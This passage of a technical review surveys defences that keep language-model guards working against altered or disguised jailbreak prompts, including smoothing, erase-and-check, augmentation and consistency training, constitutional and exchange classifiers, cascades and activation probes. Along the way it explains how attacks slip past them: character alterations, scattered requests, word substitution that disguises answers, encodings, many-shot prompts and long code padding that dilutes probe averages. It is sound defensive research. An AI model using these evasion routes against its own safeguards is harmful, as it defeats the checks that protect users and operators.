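The defence also takes more computation, because ten copies require ten answers, and it can lower ordinary performance. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a harmful answer. They report that it avoids the loss in a test of following instructions while staying about as robust. It is hard to see from the description why it would stay robust, because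 if the changes break a jailbreak, the copies look safe, and the system would then answer the original prompt with the jailbreak intact.

Later methods alter the copies in other ways. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that keep the meaning, which should do less damage to ordinary prompts than random typos. The 2025 paper on smoothed embeddings adds random noise to the embeddings instead of changing the text. Its method, RESTA, votes on each token only at the start of the answer, which takes less compute than generating many full answers. This makes sense if refusal depends mostly on the opening words, as Qi and colleagues found, but it would not protect a model if the answer turned harmful later. RESTA also requires access to the model's internals.

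### What SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes

Certified robustness is a proof that no change of a stated kind and size can defeat a defence, whereas a test only shows how the defence did against particular attacks. Researchers first developed the voting approach, known as randomised smoothing, for images, where they can add a little numerical noise to every pixel. Text is made of separate tokens, so there is no direct equivalent, and *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) argues that the theory needs reworking before it can apply to language. The approach also takes a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) says it usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, and studies how the guarantee weakens with fewer.

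SmoothLLM needs far fewer copies because its certificate assumes something about the attack. It supposes that a jailbreak relies on an added string, and that the jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters of the string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it was false. The success rate fell quickly as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

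$$\text{success rate}(k) \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013.$$

According to this curve, about 1.3% of attempts would succeed however many characters changed.

They replace the old assumption with a weaker one, that an attack survives $k$ or more changes with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance $\alpha$ that a single copy is safe then satisfies

$$\alpha \geq (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ changes fall in the added string}].$$

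In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the added string, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters at random. On the curve, the attack's success rate is below 5% at $k = 6$. At least six changes land in the string about 98% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least $0.95 \times 0.98$, or about 0.93. With ten copies, the voting formula gives the defence a success rate above 99.9%.

This figure is probably too optimistic. The assumption applies to each attack string, but the 5% is an average over many strings. If one string in twenty survived almost any change and the others never did, the average would also be 5%. All ten copies would then fail together for the strings that survive, and the defence would succeed only about 95% of the time. An operator using the certificate needs to know how much the survival rate varies between attack strings, as well as its average.

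Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters, and they assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the random copies. Robey and colleagues ran an adaptive test in 2023. The gibberish attack can't be optimised directly against SmoothLLM, so they optimised it against a similar defence they had built and then used the results on SmoothLLM. These attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones, but they may have failed because the stand-in was a poor match, so the result is only weak reassurance. An attacker who knew about the defence could also switch from gibberish to readable wording, which had already done much better.

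### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the added text. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes up to $d$ tokens from a prompt in every permitted way and runs a guard (the paper's "safety filter") on the original and each shortened version. If the guard flags any of them, the system flags the prompt.

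The proof is short. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the filter flags the text $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $H(x)$ be the verdict of erase-and-check. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful prompt $P$ and inserts at most $d$ tokens to make $P'$. One of the permitted deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves $P$, so the filter is certain to check $P$ itself. Therefore

$$H(P') \geq h(P).$$

Averaging both sides over a set of harmful prompts shows that erase-and-check catches at least as many of them after an attack as the filter catches without one. This holds even for an adaptive attacker who knows exactly how the defence works, as long as they only insert tokens and stay within the limit.

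The number of checks depends on where the added tokens might be. If they can only come at the end, allowing for 20 of them takes 21 checks. If they form one block anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it takes 1,811. If they can be scattered, the system has to try every possible set of deletions. For up to three tokens out of 100, that is

$$\binom{100}{0}+\binom{100}{1}+\binom{100}{2}+\binom{100}{3} = 1+100+4{,}950+161{,}700 = 166{,}751.$$

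Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small, fast classifier, as one of their filters. For scattered tokens, each prompt took an average of 0.32 seconds with up to two deletions, 4.59 seconds with up to four and 28.11 seconds with up to six.

False alarms add up here, as they do when a guard checks each example in a long prompt separately. If each check independently had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, running 1,811 checks would flag about 84% of harmless prompts. Deleting a word can also reverse a sentence's meaning, as when "never" is removed from "I would never hurt my neighbour". In the tests, however, DistilBERT passed 98.3% of harmless prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens deleted. The researchers had trained it on shortened versions of harmless prompts, and its errors on similar texts were presumably far from independent.

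DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful test prompts in plain form, so the certified detection rate was 100%. With Llama 2 as the filter, it was 92%. These rates may not hold for other prompts, because the harmful prompts used in training and testing all came from one collection, and ChatGPT wrote the harmless ones. DistilBERT may therefore have learned to recognise the source, the shortcut that Fomin suspected in probes. If a filter caught only 70% of plain harmful requests in real use, the certified detection rate would drop to 70%.

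The guarantee covers inserted tokens but not changed letters. If "library" has become "libary", erase-and-check can delete the misspelled word but can't restore the correct one, so the filter never checks the original request. Look-alike characters, encodings and indirect wording fall outside the guarantee for the same reason. An inserted symbol can also fall outside it if the symbol changes how the rest of the word splits into tokens. Cleaning the text first would help with some of these cases, but the proof would then apply only if the cleaning restored the request exactly.

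Harmful demonstrations, by contrast, are inserted text, so the guarantee could in principle cover them, but they are long. Five demonstrations of 50 tokens each add 250 tokens, and finding them as a block inside a 270-token prompt would take 36,376 checks. If the system assumed that they came first and deleted only from the start, it would need 251. For a many-shot prompt, even deleting only from the start would take thousands of checks on very long texts. Having the guard judge the final request separately would take much less computation.

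Faster versions of the method lack the proof. One checks only a random 30% of the shortened versions. It caught more than 90% of attacked prompts with up to 20 tokens added at the end, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another deletes one token at a time, always choosing the deletion that makes the text look most harmful to the filter. After nine rounds, it caught more than 94% of attacked prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of harmless ones. In both tests, the attack was designed to fool only the filter and did not account for the deletions. Because these versions lack the proof, an attack that did account for them could lower the detection rates.

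## Training for the same verdict on altered text

Cleaning and voting work around a guard model that handles altered text badly. Developers can instead retrain the guard to give "When does the libary open?" the same verdict as the correctly spelled question. If $G(x)$ is the guard's verdict on a text $x$, the aim is $G(a(x)) = G(x)$ for every alteration $a$ that keeps the meaning, including ones the developers haven't thought of. They can train the guard on altered copies, penalise it for scoring equivalent texts differently, or add a small network that corrects the alteration's effect inside the model.

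### Altered copies in the training data

Data augmentation starts from ordinary labelled examples. Software makes an altered copy of each text, gives it the original's label $y$, and adds it to the training set. If $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a guard with weights $\theta$ assigns to the correct label, training reduces

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\log p_\theta(y\mid a(x))\right].$$

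The second term gives the guard practice in connecting broken-up words to a verdict, which ordinary training mostly lacks.

*AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard from the software company ServiceNow that was trained on text with typing errors, digits in place of letters, paraphrases and reordered sentences. The paper doesn't compare it with a version trained without these changes, so their benefit is unknown. Wróbel and colleagues' larger guard scored an F1 of 0.694 on altered Polish text, against 0.638 for their smaller one. They attribute part of the difference to augmentation, but the larger guard also has more than three times as many parameters, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes.

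Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured how training on altered text affects general language models. They trained two copies of a small encoder in the same way, except that one also saw texts with randomly replaced characters. On a sentence similarity test with 10% of characters replaced, the copy trained on noisy text kept 59% of its normal score, while the other kept 52%. Larger models also improved. After training on noisy text, Qwen2.5-7B did 19% better at judging the sentiment of text with 30% noise, and no worse on clean text.

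Random noise is a mild test, because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage. Adversarial training imitates this by training on the worst alteration in some permitted set $A$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a\in A}\; -\log p_\theta(y\mid a(x))\right].$$

Searching through real rewordings is slow, so developers often shift the embeddings a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The shifted embeddings usually don't correspond to any actual text.

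Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, compared this shortcut with augmentation on classifiers for abusive comments. They attacked two small encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, by replacing words in the comments. They kept the altered texts that fooled the classifiers, so the original classifiers' accuracy on these texts was almost zero. The table shows accuracy on ordinary and attacked text after each kind of training.

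| Classifier and dataset | Ordinary text, before | With altered copies: ordinary / attacked | With shifted embeddings: ordinary / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 88.7% / 65.8% | 95.0% / 42.7% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 83.6% / 59.1% | 94.9% / 69.0% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 82.9% / 45.3% | 83.2% / 35.0% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 86.5% / 58.9% | 86.9% / 38.7% |

Augmentation did not hurt performance on ToxiGen, but it hurt performance severely on Jigsaw. Only 7.9% of the ordinary Jigsaw comments were toxic, so a classifier that labeled everything harmless would have been 92.1% accurate. After augmentation, RoBERTa misclassified 16.4% of comments. Missed toxic comments could account for at most 7.9 percentage points of that, so at least 8.5% of all comments were harmless ones that it flagged as toxic.

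Shifting the embeddings avoided this drawback but was unstable. The figures come from the best of ten passes through the training data. One pass after RoBERTa's best result, its accuracy on attacked Jigsaw text fell from 69.0% to 12.4%. The attacked texts were made to fool the original classifiers, so an attacker who targeted the retrained ones would probably do better than the table suggests.

### When odd spelling becomes a sign of harm

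Augmentation can teach a guard that odd spelling is itself harmful. Whether it does depends largely on which examples the developers alter. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an altered training example is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{altered})}{P(\text{safe}\mid\text{altered})}=\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{safe})}\times\frac{P(\text{altered}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{altered}\mid\text{safe})}.$$

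Suppose a training set is half harmful and half safe, and developers alter 50% of the harmful texts but only 1% of the safe ones. Harmful texts are then altered 50 times as often as safe ones, and 98% of the altered texts are harmful. A guard can do well on this data by flagging anything misspelled, which may be how the Granite Guardian models came to flag safe prompts with look-alike characters. If developers alter both groups at the same rate, the spelling carries no information about the label.

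Safe and unsafe examples are hard to balance for jailbreaks as well as for misspellings. AprielGuard's training data has about 72,000 unsafe examples with adversarial features but only about 21,000 safe ones, such as an instruction to ignore everything above and say hello. Of the adversarial examples, 77% are unsafe, compared with 25% of the rest, so the guard could learn to treat adversarial features as a sign of harm. It gives separate verdicts on harm and on manipulation, which may weaken this shortcut, but the correlation remains in the data.

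Oblakov and colleagues applied eight kinds of alteration to both harmful and safe text when they trained HiveTraceGuard-Pro. One was typing with the wrong keyboard layout, a mistake that turns Russian words into strings of Latin letters. The guard still flagged 26.2% of safe Russian requests typed this way, compared with 1.6% of those in plain form. Balanced data stops rewarding a guard for treating strange text as harmful, but a guard with 0.6 billion parameters may still be unable to read it.

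In the same test, Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of harmful requests in plain Russian and only 16% in altered Russian, but its false positive rate rose from 7% to 24%. Researchers who measured only missed harm could conclude that alteration made the guard safer. The comparison is rough because the plain set seems to contain additional requests, but it fits a guard that responds partly to how strange the text looks.

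Test sets therefore need altered safe text too, preferably with the same alterations. *SelfGuard* (2026) describes such a test for harmful text inside images. The researchers varied the font, size and colour of the text and partly covered it, then made the same changes to images of 250 harmless prompts. An easier version of the test uses ordinary pictures with questions as the harmless examples. A detector that only recognised pictures of text could do well on the easier version, but it would flag all the harmless prompts in the harder one.

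### One score for one meaning

Consistency training penalises differences between the guard's scores on different versions of a text. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is harmful, so developers can use unlabelled data. But a guard trained on this penalty alone could minimise it by giving every text the same score, which would make the guard useless.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used this approach to make guards less sensitive to the wording of a model's answers. They collected answers to prompts from ToxiGen and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, paraphrase each answer, leaving the prompts unchanged. The same model then judged which paraphrases kept the original meaning and discarded the rest.

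In their method, the guard gives each of the $n$ versions of an answer a safety score $p_i$ between 0 and 1, where 1 means safe. The method combines these into a shared target $\hat{p}$, and training reduces the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat{p}|.$$

The target depends on how the scores are spread. The method converts them to log-odds and checks for a long tail on either side. The target is the 25th percentile if some versions look much safer than the main group, the 75th if some look much less safe, and the 40th if the spread is roughly even.

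Suppose the scores are 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90. Training toward their average, 0.55, would teach the guard to call every version safe. Because the tail is on the high side, the method instead trains toward the 25th percentile, 0.35, which teaches the guard to call every version unsafe. The loss before training is 0.22.

Pinneri and Louizos measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the guard's verdict. They also tested the guard's accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate collection of labelled answers.

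| Guard | Verdict changes, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

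Verdict changes fell by about 58% on average, relative to their starting level. Accuracy rose by an average of about 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 2.5%. Targets based on the mean or median reduced accuracy, and the mean seems to have made guards more consistent partly by pushing scores towards "safe".

The rates in the table overstate how often verdicts would change in practice. Pinneri and Louizos sorted answers into those the guard scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe, and the table weights the three groups equally. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the starting rates in these groups were 50%, 83.3% and 0.25%, which average 44.5%. If most answers in ordinary use are clearly safe, far fewer verdicts would change.

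Another weakness is that the paraphrases may not keep the original meaning. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs the judging model accepted met the researchers' standard for having the same meaning. Accepting only the model's most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but rejected more than 90% of the genuine matches. Training on false matches teaches a guard to ignore differences that may matter, such as a missing "not".

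Training for consistency can also preserve a guard's mistakes. If the guard scores most versions of a harmful answer as safe and catches only a few, the method sets a high safety score as the target and trains the guard to miss those few too. The accuracy results suggest that this didn't outweigh the benefits here, but the training has no labels that could correct such an error.

### Correcting the noise inside the guard

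Lv and colleagues built Gamma-Guard after finding that altered text disturbs a guard's activations from the embeddings onward. Their design leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction network after the embedding layer. For an embedding $x$, the corrected version is

$$\tilde{x}=x+\gamma\,\Delta(x),\qquad \Delta(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The matrix $W_1$ compresses the 4,096 numbers in each embedding to 512, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $W_2$ expands the result to its original size. The number $\gamma$ controls the strength of the correction and starts near zero, so the guard initially behaves as it did before. Other components adjust the guard's attention at intervals and smooth the activations in the first few layers. Together they add less than 0.1% to the number of parameters and about 2% to the running time.

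Training used 300 original texts and 300 altered ones. If $z$ is the original guard's logits and $\hat{z}$ the corrected guard's, the loss is

$$D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{softmax}(\hat{z})\,\|\,\text{softmax}(z)\right)+\lambda\gamma^2,$$

where the softmax function turns logits into probabilities and the second term discourages large corrections. The paper doesn't spell out which text $z$ comes from when the input is altered. It must presumably be the original version, because matching the guard's verdict on the altered one would preserve its mistakes.

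The researchers tested Llama Guard 3 8B against 12 attacks from earlier work, with 100 examples per attack in each of three collections. The table groups the attacks by what they change and gives the guard's average accuracy before and after the correction.

| Change to the text | BeaverTails | XSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or symbols added at the end | 16% → 99% | 12% → 93% | 26% → 100% |
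| Words replaced | 0% → 94% | 0% → 93% | 31% → 89% |
| Sentences rewritten | 0% → 91% | 0% → 91% | 0% → 73% |
| None | 100% → 92% | 100% → 92% | 100% → 92% |

The training greatly improves accuracy on altered text, though the corrected guard is still least accurate on rewritten sentences. A substantial drawback is that it now gets 8% of unaltered texts wrong. The original guard's starting score of 100% overstates its accuracy, because the researchers treated a label as reliable only when the guard's verdict agreed with OpenAI's moderation system and a human check. Accuracy also doesn't separate false alarms from missed harm, so an operator can't tell how many innocent users the corrected guard would block.

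Correcting the embeddings provides most of the protection. In a test with five of the attacks on BeaverTails, this step alone raised accuracy from 18% or less to between 58% and 72%. Adding the attention correction at every fifth layer raised it to between 94% and 98%. The embedding correction may fall short on its own because a word's embedding contains little information about its context, so a network that processes one token at a time may be unable to recognise a misleading synonym.

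Furniturewala and Zubiaga tried removing faulty parts of a classifier instead of adding new ones. Switching off two of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, the components that control how words influence one another, raised its accuracy on attacked Jigsaw text from zero to 73.1% and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. The same method reached just 29.8% on ToxiGen, about half of what augmentation achieved. Switching off one head in Llama Guard 2 raised its accuracy on attacked text by 37.3 points, but they didn't measure the effect on ordinary text.

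A model that reads individual characters would avoid the tokenisation problem. In tests by Tao and colleagues, one such encoder kept 70% of its normal score when 10% of characters were replaced, while three encoders that read word pieces kept 49% to 55%. The character-level encoder had no special advantage when whole words were missing.

### Alterations missing from the training data

The main objection to this training is that it may protect a guard only against alterations its developers already know. Tao and colleagues found some support for this objection. Training their encoder on character noise helped only with character noise, but training it on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected it just as well against damaged characters and also kept it robust to missing words. They didn't test paraphrases.

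Rewording is harder to train for. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) points out that random noise is easy to add to letters and words with software, but hard to add to whole sentences. Random noise is also equally likely to change any word, while an attacker targets the words that most affect the verdict.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied search systems and reward models, which score text much as guards do. They found that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. For example, models that withstood word replacements could still be vulnerable to inserted sentences. A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently, similar to the one in *Guarding the Meaning*, brought only limited gains in robustness.

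Combining several kinds of training worked better, and sometimes beat training on the test attack alone. This is good evidence that models can learn something more general than defenses against particular attacks. Tamber and colleagues also found that models seemed more robust than they were when an attack had too few attempts, so they allowed up to 512 rounds of search, with 256 candidate texts in each. The studies above did not test their guards against a comparable search after training.

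Several of the encouraging results for guards come from tests that resemble the training data. Lv and colleagues drew their 600 training texts from the same three collections as their tests, and the altered training texts covered the same broad kinds of change as the altered test texts. HiveTraceGuard-Pro was trained on five of the eight alterations in its main test, and the other three were mild (all capitals, all lower case and informal rewriting).

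Pinneri and Louizos tested unfamiliar styles, including legal language and pirate talk. After training, all six guards were less likely to change a confident unsafe verdict when an answer was rewritten in these styles. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 58.3% to 37.0%. But three of the guards changed confident safe verdicts to unsafe more often, and for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B that rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from guards flagging strange writing more readily.

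Reasoning before the verdict might help with unfamiliar alterations, since a guard could interpret the text before classifying it. Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on prompts they had kept out of its training. It beat Llama Guard on the adversarial prompts (an F1 of 0.668 against 0.609) but did worse on the plain ones. The two guards differ in much more than reasoning, so tests that switch reasoning on and off in the same guard are more informative. Such tests in *AprielGuard* and in *AdaGuard* by Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) show mixed results.

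| Guard | Test | F1 without reasoning | F1 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard-8B | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | Jailbreaks and prompt injections | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| AdaGuard | WildGuard prompts | 0.846 | 0.863 |
| AdaGuard | Policies kept out of its training | 0.866 | 0.882 |
| DynaGuard-8B | The same policies | 0.796 | 0.794 |

Reasoning reduced the share of attacks Granite Guardian caught from 81% to 69%. AdaGuard improved slightly with reasoning but took 11.6 seconds per example instead of 2.6. The average F1 of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b across AdaGuard's tests fell from 0.905 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.820 at its highest. None of these comparisons tests misspelled or encoded text separately, where reasoning would have the clearest opportunity to help.

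None of these studies altered the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt and measured whether a retrained guard still caught it. A guard trained on misspelled requests may still miss a long run of misspelled demonstrations. Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment with an answering model gives some reason for caution, because training the model against many-shot prompts didn't generalise until the training examples included the substitute turn markers that an attacker might use.

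## Judging the prompt and the answer together

A guard model that handles altered text well can still miss harm if it reads only half of an exchange. Input checks read only the prompt, and some output checks read only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues found two kinds of attack that exploit this separation.

One kind of attack spreads a request across a long prompt. If someone scattered the words of a question about train times through a long document and asked the model to reassemble them, no single passage would look like a question about trains. The other kind disguises the answer. If a prompt tells the model to write "apples" whenever it means "trains", the reply seems to be about apples to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. An attacker can use both methods at once, so that the input check passes the scattered request and the output check passes the disguised answer.

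Disguising the text can also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's science score from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But the gap between those two results suggests that an attacker may find a disguise that lowers the score even less, and OpenAI's jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol barely lowered that model's score.

### Written rules as a source of training data

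Anthropic has developed two generations of classifiers against universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first in *Constitutional Classifiers* in early 2025. The "constitution" is a written list of rules for what to block and allow. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, block help with obtaining restricted chemicals but allow high-school chemistry and explanations of household products.

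A language model without safety training used these rules to write training examples, with harmful and harmless prompts and answers for every category. The researchers then had the examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and used a model to generate new attacks. They altered harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which made the classifiers less likely to treat an odd style as a sign of harm. Detection generally improved as they added more kinds of alteration. If a new danger appears, developers can add a rule and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

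The first system had two classifiers. The input classifier gave one verdict on the whole prompt. The output classifier updated its score after every token of the answer, so the system could stop a reply partway through. For an answer $t_{1:T}$ of $T$ tokens with the label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), its training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big).$$

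The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is high when the predicted probability is far from the label. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which the researchers included to limit overfitting, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The sum trains the classifier to predict, from each opening portion of an answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful. This is difficult because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words.

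The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single jailbreak got answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in a product.

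Sharma and colleagues later reran a sample of the testers' prompts to measure what each layer contributed. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training, 14% with safety training, 2% with safety training and an input classifier, and 0.5% with safety training and both classifiers. The rate was probably low even without safety training because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the guards.

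Some testers tried few-shot prompts, but none of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. This is encouraging, because harmful demonstrations in plain text give a classifier a lot of openly harmful material to recognise. But the evidence is limited, because a system that refuses 44% of ordinary traffic will stop many attacks just by being strict.

An improved version had a longer list of permitted subjects and new thresholds. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computation than the unguarded model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. People did better than the automated attacks. In Anthropic's seven-day public demonstration in February 2025, four people passed all eight levels, all in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included using encodings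 and replacing harmful words with innocent ones.

### Reading the answer beside the prompt

Cunningham and colleagues described the second generation in January 2026. It replaces the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt first and then the whole exchange so far as each part of the answer arrives. The classifier can therefore read "apples" alongside the instruction that gave the word its new meaning. Requests split into scattered pieces also become easier to recognise once the answer begins, because the answer often puts the pieces back together.

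The researchers gave their existing input classifier the answer as well as the prompt, and this worked without a new training method. Because a larger model now processed the answers, the system used 50% more computing than separate input and output classifiers.

Anthropic compared the two designs by paying outside testers to find attacks that worked on eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to at least six of the eight. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and testers reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

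An exchange classifier should also work well on harmful few-shot prompts, because it can assess a vague final request together with the demonstrations before it and the answer after it. However, the comparison doesn't give separate results for few-shot prompts, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

### Checking most traffic cheaply

Most exchanges are harmless, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes computing. A cascade uses a cheap classifier on everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the system escalates a share $e$ of traffic, the average cost is

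$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2.$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. With the second stage's compute, $c_2$, set to 1, the average compute is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. To save much more, the researchers had to reduce the first stage's compute.

The whole system cost 5.4 times less to run than the single exchange classifier. A newer second-stage model and better engineering cut costs by a factor of three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of roughly two.

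A cascade has a weakness that the cost formula doesn't show. If the first stage misses a harmful exchange, the second stage never reads it. Let $m_1$ be the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage misses, and $m_2$ the share of the escalated ones that the second stage then misses. The false negative rate is

$$m_1 + (1-m_1)\,m_2.$$

If the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5% of those the first flags, the cascade misses 6.9%, more than either stage alone. Operators therefore set a low threshold for flagging at the first stage. This causes many false alarms, but the second stage will clear most of them.

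Google DeepMind uses a different rule. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe a cascade for prompts about cyberattacks that starts with a probe and has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. For a probe score $s$, the verdict is

$$\begin{cases}\text{safe} & \text{if } s \leq \tau_1,\\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2,\\ \text{unsafe} & \text{if } s \geq \tau_2.\end{cases}$$

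The probe classifies the clear cases, harmful or harmless, and the system passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. When this cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably by sending it fewer than 8% of prompts. The error bars overlap considerably, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. The results also depend on the researchers' choice to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense for a popular product but isn't the only reasonable weighting.

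### A probe that follows the conversation

A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations that the answering model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

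At each token $t$, their probe estimates the probability that the whole exchange is harmful:

$$p(y=1\mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\!\left(W^{\top}\psi_t + b\right).$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the exchange up to token $t$, and $\psi_t$ is the model's activations at token $t$, concatenated across all layers. Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the resulting logit into a probability.

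If the system acted on every token separately, one misleading token could stop a harmless reply. During training, the probe therefore averages its logits over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(W^{\top}\psi_{t-k}+b\right).$$

The researchers averaged logits over $M = 16$ tokens. If one token has a logit of 12 and the other 15 have logits of −4, the average is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%, so the spike doesn't trigger a flag. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

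Smoothing doesn't solve the problem of shared openings. Training labels apply to whole exchanges, so a harmful exchange teaches the probe to distrust even its innocent first sentences. The researchers addressed this by giving each position a weight $w_t$ in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

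The constant $\tau$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Suppose the smoothed logits at three positions are −4, −3 and 2. The weights are then about 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, so nearly all the loss comes from the third position. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is only 0.16, compared with 2.40 for an unweighted average, so the probe can score the innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores give a loss of 2.11, so training strongly discourages the false alarm at the third position.

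The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work they had excluded from the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, fewer than against the small classifier from the first cascade and slightly more than against the larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse without the smoothing, without the weighting, or when it read fewer layers. It also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which is a drawback because the system is meant to let scientists work.

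### Long prompts and typing errors

The researchers cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens when they tested the probe, which leaves an important gap for many-shot prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that these prompts would succeed again with 256 demonstrations, which would take about 32,000 tokens.

Kramár and colleagues found that a probe averaging its scores over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks in which a harmful request accompanied a huge amount of computer code. In a long prompt, a few harmful tokens barely change the average. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score 5 and 99,900 harmless ones score −3, the average is −2.99, almost the same as for a prompt with no harmful text.

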